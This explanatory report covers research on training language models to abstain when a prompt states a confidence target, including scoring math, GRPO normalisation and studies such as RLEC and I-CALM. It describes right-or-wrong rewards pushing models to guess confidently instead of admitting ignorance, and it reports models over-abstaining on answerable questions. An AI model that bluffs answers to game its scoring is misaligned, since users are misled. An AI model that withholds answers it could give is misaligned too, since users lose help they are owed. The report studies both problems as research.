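# Training language models to abstain when instructed, and what they do without the instruction

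## What does it mean to reward abstention only when it is asked for?

A language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may answer a question even when it can't do so reliably, or it may abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Developers can train a model to abstain by awarding it points for doing so. In instruction-conditioned training, some research groups award these points only if the prompt (the text given to the model) includes an instruction to admit ignorance or states the penalty for a wrong answer. This does not establish how the model will respond when the prompt includes neither, which this report calls its uninstructed behaviour.

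A developer can ask a model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, with and without the instruction "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". In training with the instruction, the right date earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong date loses 3. Without it, the right date earns 1 point and any other response earns 0, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong date. Alternatively, the developer can leave questions without the instruction out of this part of the training, so that responses to them are not scored at all.

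Adding a sentence that tells the model to abstain is not enough without training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the birthday question to DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, and asked it to reply only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the real date is in autumn.

### Wrong answers, abstentions and coverage

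Each of those three dates is a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an explainer for the general public, defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. Experiments on question answering use a cruder definition because a program has to count the hallucinations. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) treats every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

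Researchers also have to define what counts as an abstention. He and colleagues search the output for one fixed phrase, "I am not sure". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, instead have another language model grade each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. In one example from their grading instructions, a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and replies that it doesn't know the names but that he has three children. The response is graded incorrect because he has two, even though the model admitted that it didn't know their names.

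A model that abstains on everything never hallucinates, so the number of errors means little without the share of questions the model answers, which researchers call coverage. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%, but the second also answers 72% of all questions correctly, against just under 5% for the first. These rates don't show which model is better at separating the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The second might do just as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

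### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as a birthday that appears only once, follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits the text well must get many such facts wrong. Later stages of training could in principle remove these errors. One of these stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes several responses to a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem. The program scores each response, and the training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

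The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Let q be the model's chance of being right on a given question. Answering then earns q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0, which is just q, on average. Abstaining earns 0. Since q is never below 0, a guess never does worse than an abstention, and it does better as soon as there is any chance at all of hitting the right answer. A random birthday is right once in 365 tries. That is a tiny gain per question, but, as OpenAI notes, over thousands of questions it puts the guesser ahead of the model that admits ignorance. (Some groups score +1 and −1 instead. The argument goes through unchanged so long as an abstention scores the same as an error.)

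*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the preprint that appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, proves that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the model believes about the right answer. An abstention always scores 0. Some concrete answer must score 1, and the list of plausible answers is finite, so at least one answer on it has a positive chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining.

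One can follow the same thing through a single training step. Many groups use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each response with the average of the responses drawn for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight responses to one question: two correct, five wrong and one "I don't know". Under 1/0 scoring the average is 0.25. The correct answers stand 0.75 above it, and the wrong answers and the abstention all stand 0.25 below it, so the update makes "I don't know" less likely by the same margin as a false statement. Now let a wrong answer cost 3 points. The average falls to −1.625. The correct answers stand 2.625 above it and the abstention stands 1.625 above it, while the wrong answers stand 1.375 below. The update now favours abstaining over being wrong. (GRPO also rescales these differences before it uses them, which turns out to cause trouble of its own.)

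The argument shows what the scoring favours, but it doesn't show how far any real model has gone in that direction. Kalai and his co-authors write mainly about benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare models, most of which score answers as right or wrong. Those scores affect models indirectly, because developers partly rely on them to choose between models and training methods. Extending the argument to RLVR takes a short extra step, since there the score is itself the training signal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make that link explicitly in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, and describe the result as a good test-taker rather than an honest communicator. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the preprint he co-wrote, Vempala makes the same complaint about post-training in general. If "I don't know" and an error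 draw the same penalty, he argues, the model gains nothing by saying "I don't know".

Right-or-wrong scoring gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors. But the newer model still abstained on about half of the questions, so the incentive to guess can't be the only influence on how these models behave.

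### From a penalty to a threshold

The remedy is to make a wrong answer worse than no answer. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. Answering now earns, on average,

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L.

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when

q > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence target, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so a target of 75% needs a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) With this penalty, a model that has a 60% chance of being right should abstain, because answering earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average. At 80%, it should answer, because answering earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2.

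| Confidence target t | Error penalty L | Average score for answering at q = 0.6 | At q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a target of 0, the penalty is zero and scoring is the ordinary right-or-wrong kind. As the target approaches 100%, the penalty grows without limit, and a target of 99% already requires L = 99.

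A model that followed the rule perfectly would be right on at least a share t of the questions it answered, and usually on more, because t is the lowest chance of being right it would accept on any single question. But a model can reach that share without following the rule. For example, a model that is certain of half its questions and has a 60% chance on the other half would be right 80% of the time if it answered them all. That meets a 75% target on average, yet the model would score higher by abstaining on every question in the weaker half. He and colleagues also stress that the guarantee applies only to an ideal model, since a real one may misjudge its own chances or may not have learned the rule fully.

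A model that misjudges its chances of being right is poorly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 75% of the days when she gives a 75% chance of rain. Likewise, when a calibrated language model gives its answers a 75% chance of being right, about 75% of them are. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, but later training can make it worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that show the pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated.

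A model can be perfectly calibrated, however, without ever abstaining. If it answered every question wrongly and attached "0% confident" to each answer, it would have no calibration error. The 2025 preprint therefore proposes a standard called behavioural calibration, under which the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the target and otherwise abstains. Researchers can test this without asking the model for a probability, by varying the target and counting right and wrong answers. Wu and colleagues add a check for excessive caution. If the model were made to answer the questions it abstained on, the share it got right should be lower than the target.

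An exam board could also give zero for wrong answers and part marks for blanks, which would leave the model with the same choice. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. An answer with probability q of being correct earns q on average, so the model should answer when q exceeds t. With t = 0.75, it should abstain if its chance of being correct is 60% and answer if it is 80%. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into the earlier scores of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), and this rescaling never changes which option is best. Kalai and colleagues prefer part marks in their own experiments because people find them easier to grasp.

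Other groups also reward abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the reward for "I don't know" to adjust the tradeoff between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model receives a fixed reward, above 0 and at most 1, if it stops and hands the question over, even partway through an answer. The equivalence applies only to what an ideal model would decide. During training, the size of the rewards and penalties also matters, because prompts with very large penalties can outweigh the rest.

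### Putting the rule in the prompt

So far, nothing requires the model to know the scoring. Kalai and colleagues observe that penalties for errors have traditionally been applied during marking and were "invisible to the model". They propose printing the scoring next to the question, which they call an open rubric, as opposed to a closed rubric, which leaves the scoring unstated. In their preprint, they suggest the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the points for each outcome. For a target of 0, they suggest an instruction to make a best guess, as in an exam. Human exams have long worked this way. Examples include the American SAT, which used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam. Candidates could read the rule on the paper and decide when to guess.

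The case for doing this rests on the fact that errors do not all cost the same. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, and a made-up load limit for a lift could do a great deal. No single level of caution suits both, and with a closed rubric the ranking of models depends on a penalty that nobody has told them about. The SimpleQA figures show it. With no penalty o4-mini leads by 24 points to 22 per hundred questions. With a penalty of 1 it scores 24 − 75 = −51, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4. State the penalty, and one model can in principle do well at every setting, by guessing when guessing is free and holding back when it isn't. (In a similar comparison for the *Nature* article, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy once the prompt told both to guess.)

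The weakness of this approach is that people rarely write a confidence threshold into a real question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. In the terms used here, L is greater than 0 even when the user gives no threshold. But the ranking doesn't determine how much greater, so a target of 5% would satisfy it as well as one of 95%.

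### Three ways to set up the training

Research groups combine the scoring and the prompt in different ways, and this affects how a model behaves without the instruction more than the choice between penalties and partial credit does.

With a **hidden penalty**, the prompt contains only the question, and the reward subtracts a fixed amount for each error. Kalai and colleagues say that most earlier work on penalties left them out of the instructions. This method is a useful comparison for instruction-conditioned training because the model trains on the plain question. If the training works, the model should abstain without being asked, at least on questions like those in the training set. But it learns only one level of caution, and He and colleagues point out that changing the level generally means retraining or choosing another model. Nor is the model trained to guess when a user asks it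 to. The habit of abstaining may also fail to carry over to plain questions on a new subject or in the middle of a long conversation, because these may not resemble the training prompts closely enough.

With a **fixed instruction**, every training prompt contains the same request to abstain when unsure. Zhang and colleagues re-ran an existing method, TruthRL, this way. Their prompt includes the line "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'", and the reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The prompt doesn't specify how uncertain the model should be before it abstains, so the model has to learn the threshold by trial and error from the reward, where L = 1 means t = 0.5. For models trained on accuracy alone, the same group used a prompt without the line about uncertainty. The two kinds of model therefore differ in both prompt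 and reward, and comparing them can't separate the two effects. Because every abstention prompt contains the instruction, the reward also doesn't determine what the model should do without it. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure would earn the same reward as one that did so only when it saw that line.

In some training, the prompt states a confidence target t that varies from one example to the next, and the penalty for a wrong answer varies with it. Wu and colleagues drew t at random between 0 and 1 and borrowed the wording of the 2025 preprint. He and colleagues drew it between 0 and 0.9, except in about a tenth of cases, where they set it to exactly 0, and told the model to give a final answer only if it was at least that confident. This is the fullest version of instruction-conditioned training, since the right response to the same question depends on the number in the prompt.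 Training with a target of 0 does not cover prompts that state no target. Abstentions then earn no more than errors, as in ordinary RLVR, but the prompt still tells the model to answer however unsure it is, and someone who types a bare question has not said that. The training does not settle whether the model should treat a missing target as 0, as some middling value, or as a sign that targets don't apply. He and colleagues report no test in which they removed the sentence about confidence and gave the trained model the question alone.

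A developer could also mix plain questions into the same training and score them the ordinary way, as in the birthday example. The reward would then favour guessing on plain questions.

We therefore need to know whether a model trained this way learns to follow the instruction, abstaining more as the stated target rises and answering when the prompt allows a guess. We also need to know what it does when asked for Kalai's birthday with no instruction to be careful.

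## Can a model follow an instruction to answer only when it is sure enough?

To follow an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", a model has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold in the prompt. It can fail at either step. A model that overestimates its chances answers too often at every threshold, and a model that ignores the threshold abstains as often at 10% as at 90%.

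### Stating the scoring to ordinary models

Chat models already learn to follow many kinds of instruction, so the simplest experiment is to include the scoring with the question and see what changes. Kalai and colleagues did this for their *Nature* article in February 2026, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, both without the scoring (a closed rubric) and with it (an open rubric). The open rubric offered partial credit for abstaining, for example half a point at a target of 50%, and the researchers converted the results to the equivalent scale with an error penalty L. Each score below averages two attempts at every question.

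| Model | L = 0, closed | L = 0, open | L = 1, closed | L = 1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The two closed-rubric columns score the same answers, so the gap between them is the share of questions a model got wrong. GPT-5, for example, got 49% right and 44% wrong, and abstained on 7%. All four models scored higher when the prompt stated a penalty of 1. With that penalty, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the models must have reduced their wrong answers by more than their right ones.

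At higher penalties they didn't respond nearly enough. All four models abstained more as the target rose, but at L = 3 and L = 9 every one of them scored below zero. Let C be the share of questions a model gets right and W the share it gets wrong. The score C − LW is negative exactly when

C/(C + W) < L/(1 + L) = t,

which means that accuracy on the answered questions is below the target. So with a stated target of 75%, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right, and with a target of 90%, fewer than 90% were. A program that printed "I don't know" 4,326 times would have scored zero and beaten all four.

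The models were much better at following an instruction to guess. On plain SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini abstained 63.2% of the time. When the prompt gave no credit for abstaining and told it to make its best guess, it abstained 1.5% of the time. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right, so most of the earlier abstentions had been sensible. The table shows a milder version of this for Claude Opus 4.5, which left about a third of the plain questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess.

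Other models hardly reacted to a stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Their prompts offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. On GSM8K, abstentions and errors barely changed as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong at that penalty loses about 9 points per question on average.

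It isn't clear why the two experiments gave such different results. Mohamadi and colleagues used older models and a different kind of question. A model that works through a school mathematics problem always arrives at some answer, but it may produce nothing that looks reliable when asked about an obscure vice-president. The wording also differed, with one prompt rewarding abstaining and the other penalising errors, but Kalai and colleagues tried the penalty wording in a small side test and found similar performance.

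### How far a better prompt can go

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used prompting without any training. Their prompt contains a request for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, a set of payoffs, and five principles, one of which is to make no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 when q is above 70%. The payoffs therefore imply a confidence target of 70%, although the prompt doesn't include one.

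The researchers used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess. These guesses show whether the model was abstaining on questions it would have got wrong or just abstaining more often overall.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53% |
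| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 99.9% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 19% of those that would have been right. This was a better balance than when the model was simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With that instruction, it answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of its right answers, while Llama answered just 0.2% of the questions. Even with I-CALM, all three models were wrong on more than 30% of the questions they answered, so none met the 70% target that I-CALM's payoffs imply.

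Asking the model to state its confidence kept it from abstaining too often. Without this request, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%. It answered 76% without the payoffs and 68% without the principles, and in both cases a larger share of its answers was wrong. Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method that keeps only the answers in which the model states the most confidence. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. I-CALM did 28.7% better on average across the three models, but most of that comes from a 78% gain for Llama. For GPT-5 mini, the simpler method was about 8% ahead.

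Their most informative test for the present question used extreme payoffs. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, together with the target that each set of payoffs implies. The share of questions answered follows from the other rates that Zong and colleagues report. (The first row has the same payoffs as before but a higher error rate, which matches the version of the prompt without the five principles.)

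| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied target | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | about 69% | 42% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 45% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | about 69% | 43% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | about 43% | 29% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect, though it should have made the model answer only the questions it was surest of. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 made the model answer less often, but not by enough. A right answer earned only 1 point, so the model should have abstained every time, yet GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions. The payoffs seem to encourage abstention in general, but the model does not seem to calculate a threshold from them.

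### Training on a stated target

If the prompt alone isn't enough, the next step is to train the model with the stated penalty as its actual reward. Wu and colleagues tried this in December 2025 and called it Explicit Risk Thresholding. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, with a randomly drawn target in each prompt. They then tested it on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

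The model learned to abstain, and its wrong answers became rarer during training. But it abstained about equally often regardless of the confidence target in the prompt. At t = 0, where wrong guesses carry no penalty, it abstained so much that it often got fewer problems right than a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. At t = 1, where only complete certainty would justify an answer, it still gave wrong answers. The ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the target rose.

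Wu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They thought the range of targets made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy, and they switched to methods in which the model states its confidence and a separate rule decides whether to show the answer. Their result left open whether something in the training had prevented the model from learning to follow a target, or whether no single model can.

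### How GRPO can erase the penalty

He and colleagues trace the failure to one step in GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update makes each response more or less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across questions, which is often helpful. Here, however, the size of the reward is supposed to distinguish a cautious prompt from a permissive one.

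Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, abstaining twice and answering wrongly six times. The table shows the calculation for this group at a penalty of 1 (a target of 50%) and a penalty of 9 (a target of 90%). In each pair of numbers, the first is for the abstentions and the second is for the wrong answers.

| Step | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0 and −1 | 0 and −9 |
| Group average | −0.75 | −6.75 |
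| After subtracting the average | +0.75 and −0.25 | +6.75 and −2.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1.73 and −0.58 | +1.73 and −0.58 |

The ninefold increase in the penalty no longer shows in the last row. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses earns the higher reward, the advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for those responses and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the rest. Neither expression contains the rewards. In the example, ρ is one quarter, so the advantages are √3, or 1.73, and −0.58.

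A group in which every response earns the same reward also carries no information about the size of the penalty, because all its advantages are zero. Only a group with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves some of that information. In a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage after the division is +0.44 at L = 1 and +1.15 at L = 9, so the higher penalty favours abstaining more. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare from the start of training and became rarer. Groups with a single reward came to dominate, and most of the others had two different rewards.

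The formula may also explain why Wu and colleagues' model abstained too much at t = 0, although He and colleagues don't make this point. At a target of 1%, a wrong answer loses only about 0.01 points, but in a group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, the division magnifies that difference until the advantages are again +1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for a wrong answer. The update therefore favours abstaining over guessing as strongly at a target of 1% as at one of 99%. Targets drawn at random between 0 and 1 are almost never exactly 0, so nearly every such group would have pushed the model towards abstaining.

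To test the diagnosis, He and colleagues first reproduced the failure by training a model with Wu and colleagues' method. Its abstention rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 almost coincided throughout training. They then drew 16 responses per question instead of 8, to make groups with all three outcomes more likely. This roughly doubled the computation needed to generate responses, and the abstention rates still largely overlapped. Finally, they added the division to their own method, which normally omits it, and the model stopped distinguishing between targets. This last comparison is the strongest evidence because it changes only the suspected step. It also counts against the explanation that a wide range of targets is too noisy to learn from, since the method works across targets from 0 to 0.9 without the division.

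### Keeping large penalties under control

Without the division, the group at L = 9 in the example above produces updates nine times as large as those from the group at L = 1. The same model learns from both, so prompts with high targets can outweigh the rest. The number of high-target groups also varies between training batches, so the size of the updates fluctuates.

He and colleagues' method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), deals with this by shrinking the rewards at high targets. It multiplies every reward for a prompt by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number of the researchers' choosing. An abstention still earns 0. On average, answering now earns

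(1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The best decision is therefore the same for every value of b, and only the strength of the training signal changes. The table shows the reward for a right answer followed by the reward for a wrong one.

| Target t | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and −0.11 | 0.95 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
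| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 0.32 and −2.85 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

With b = 0, which leaves the original rewards unchanged, the model learned to distinguish between targets fairly early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. With b = 1, no penalty exceeds 1 point and training was more stable, but the model failed to distinguish between targets at all. This is probably because a right answer and a wrong one always differ by exactly 1 point, whatever the target (last column), so a group containing only right and wrong answers again carries no information about t. With b = 0.5, a clear difference between targets appeared only after about 400 training steps.

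RLEC therefore starts with b = 0 and raises it steadily to 1 by the end of training. Early updates teach the model that the target matters, and later ones are small enough not to disturb what it has learned. Keeping b at 0.5 brought the model slightly closer to its targets, but He and colleagues preferred the schedule because that model got the most questions right when it had to answer them all (57.4%, against 57.2% with b fixed at 0.5 and 57.0% with b fixed at 0). They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. Removing the division matters far more than the choice of b, provided b isn't held at 1.

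### What the trained model does

The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 30,000 examples. Half were competition mathematics problems, and the other half came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions with accompanying paragraphs. They used a version in which one or both of the relevant paragraphs may be missing, so the model sometimes lacks the evidence it needs. They tested the models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

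On average across the eight sets, raising the stated target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstentions from about 19% to about 49% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%. Only the number in the prompt differed between these tests, so the model's decision to answer depended on the target and not just on general caution. Three comparison models hardly changed: one trained with right-or-wrong rewards, one with a fixed penalty of 1, and one by Wu and colleagues' method.

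The model also responded to small changes in the accuracy target. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01 and sampled 1,024 responses per problem at each step. Abstentions increased steadily, and accuracy on the answered problems generally met or exceeded the target. At low targets, raising the target eliminated many wrong answers while the share of right answers stayed nearly the same. The pattern continued smoothly up to 0.95, although the targets used in training went no higher than 0.90.

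The excessive caution at t = 0 was also largely gone, so learning to abstain at high targets had reduced the models' ability to answer little or not at all. When the prompt set the target to 0, the smaller model got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. For the larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

He et al. call this, to their knowledge, the first successful training of a single language model to follow explicit confidence targets. Their results, from one training run on each of two models in the same family, show that such training is possible, but not that a model will reach the accuracy set in the prompt. At a target of 0.9, the smaller model's average accuracy was only 81%.

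### Following the number without meeting the target

He and colleagues test each model at ten accuracy targets from 0 to 0.9. They measure how far its accuracy on answered questions falls below each target, counting zero if it meets the target, and average the ten results. They also calculate a score in which, for a target t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns nothing. The table compares the larger RLEC model with the same model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, on four of the eight test sets. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified (a revised version of SimpleQA) both test factual knowledge.

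| Test set | Shortfall, right-or-wrong training | Shortfall, RLEC | Score, right-or-wrong training | Score, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.221 | 0.000 | −0.169 | 0.091 |
| GPQA | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.026 | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.265 | 0.209 | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.372 | 0.368 | −0.309 | −0.132 |

The shortfall vanished on AIME but barely moved on SimpleQA-Verified, although the score there improved a good deal. Both SimpleQA-Verified results would follow if the model answered fewer questions without getting a noticeably larger share of them right. When it had to answer everything, it got 8.3% right. A shortfall of 0.368 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 9% on the questions it chose to answer at targets of 0.1 and above. (This assumes that it answered something at every target, since the researchers count accuracy as zero where a model answers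 nothing.) The model therefore did little better than chance at abstaining on the questions it would get wrong. Its score rose because it gave fewer wrong answers, and would have risen further, to 0, if it had never answered.

He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model less room to separate questions it can answer from those it can't. That helps explain why accuracy didn't rise. But a model that accurately estimated its chance of being right would have abstained on nearly everything at a target of 0.9, and the tested model's shortfall shows that it was not choosing well which questions to answer at high targets. Part of the reason may be that the training material consisted of mathematics problems and questions with paragraphs attached, which gave the model little practice in judging facts recalled from memory. Model size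 may matter too, though the larger model's shortfall on this test (0.368) was only slightly smaller than the smaller model's (0.381).

To follow the instruction, a model must both estimate its chance of being right and act on the number in the prompt. RLEC taught the model to act on the number, but its estimates remained poor on obscure facts, and responding sensibly to the number can't make up for that. Kalai and colleagues' negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 also came from obscure factual questions, but those scores alone can't show which ability was lacking.

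The shortfall is also a poor test of whether a model follows the instruction at all. The smaller model trained with b fixed at 1 did not distinguish between targets, yet it had a slightly better average shortfall than the standard RLEC version, 0.109 against 0.114, with the eight test sets weighted equally.

### Can one model serve every penalty?

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a single model can't perform well at every penalty, because a model with a limited number of parameters can only have one balance between caution and coverage. Their evidence comes from a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each copy trained with a different fixed penalty (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20). They then scored each copy at every penalty.

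No copy was the best at every penalty. The one trained with L = 0 scored 0.837 points per puzzle with no penalty for errors, the best result at that setting, but −2.36 with a penalty of 20. Over the same range, the score of the copy trained with L = 5 fell only from 0.659 to 0.547. At a penalty of 20, the copy trained with L = 10 scored best, at 0.559, because the one trained with L = 20 abstained on every puzzle.

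These results show that different penalties call for different behaviour, as the threshold formula already implies, but they don't show that a single model can't learn all of those behaviours. Every training prompt included the same instruction to say "I don't know" without sufficient confidence, and none included the penalty. Even a model with unlimited capacity could not have told from the prompt whether the penalty for an error was 1 point or 20. The best it could do was learn the one level of caution that its own reward favoured, as each copy did. Testing the claim about capacity would have required putting the penalty in the prompt and training a single copy on all the penalties.

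RLEC trains one model on many stated targets, and the model varies its behaviour, so the claim is false in its strong form, at least for models of 4 billion parameters and above. A weaker version could still be true: a single model might follow every target tolerably but do worse at each one than a specialist trained for that target alone. He and colleagues offer only one good comparison of this kind, at t = 0, where the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards is in effect the specialist. RLEC was 0.8 points behind it with the smaller model and level with it with the larger. This would fit a small effect of capacity, but a gap of 0.8 points between single training runs is weak evidence. Their only other fixed-penalty model, at t = 0.5, also used the division by the standard deviation, so comparing it with RLEC would mix the effects of the two changes.

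Reinforced Hesitation supports He and colleagues' account of why the earlier training failed. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a version of the algorithm that omits the division by the standard deviation, and the size of the penalty, L, had clear effects. With L = 1, the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. With L = 10, abstentions rose sharply to about 90% after about 80 training steps, then settled at about 40%. With L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. RLEC's smaller rewards are meant to prevent such instability.

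The weaker claim would be easy to test directly. Someone could train a seventh copy of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles, with all six penalties stated in its prompts, and compare it with each specialist at that specialist's penalty. Neither group reports this comparison.

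## What could a model have learned from such training, and how could one tell?

Judging which answers are likely to be right is a different ability from withholding the doubtful ones. Training could improve a model's judgment without changing how it behaves when it isn't instructed to abstain.

### Knowing and acting

Saying that a model knows whether it is right means only that something measurable in the model, such as the probability it gives to its chosen answer, differs between its right and wrong answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured this separately from the decision to abstain. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice, with no option to abstain, and it got 63.7% right. When they added the option, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained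 on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would skip in the second. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

However, GPT-4o acted on its confidence rather badly. It abstained on more than half of the questions, but this raised its accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%. Yet the researchers report that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. If that held for these questions, and a program had kept only the 43% of answers with the highest confidence, at least 80% of those answers would have been right.

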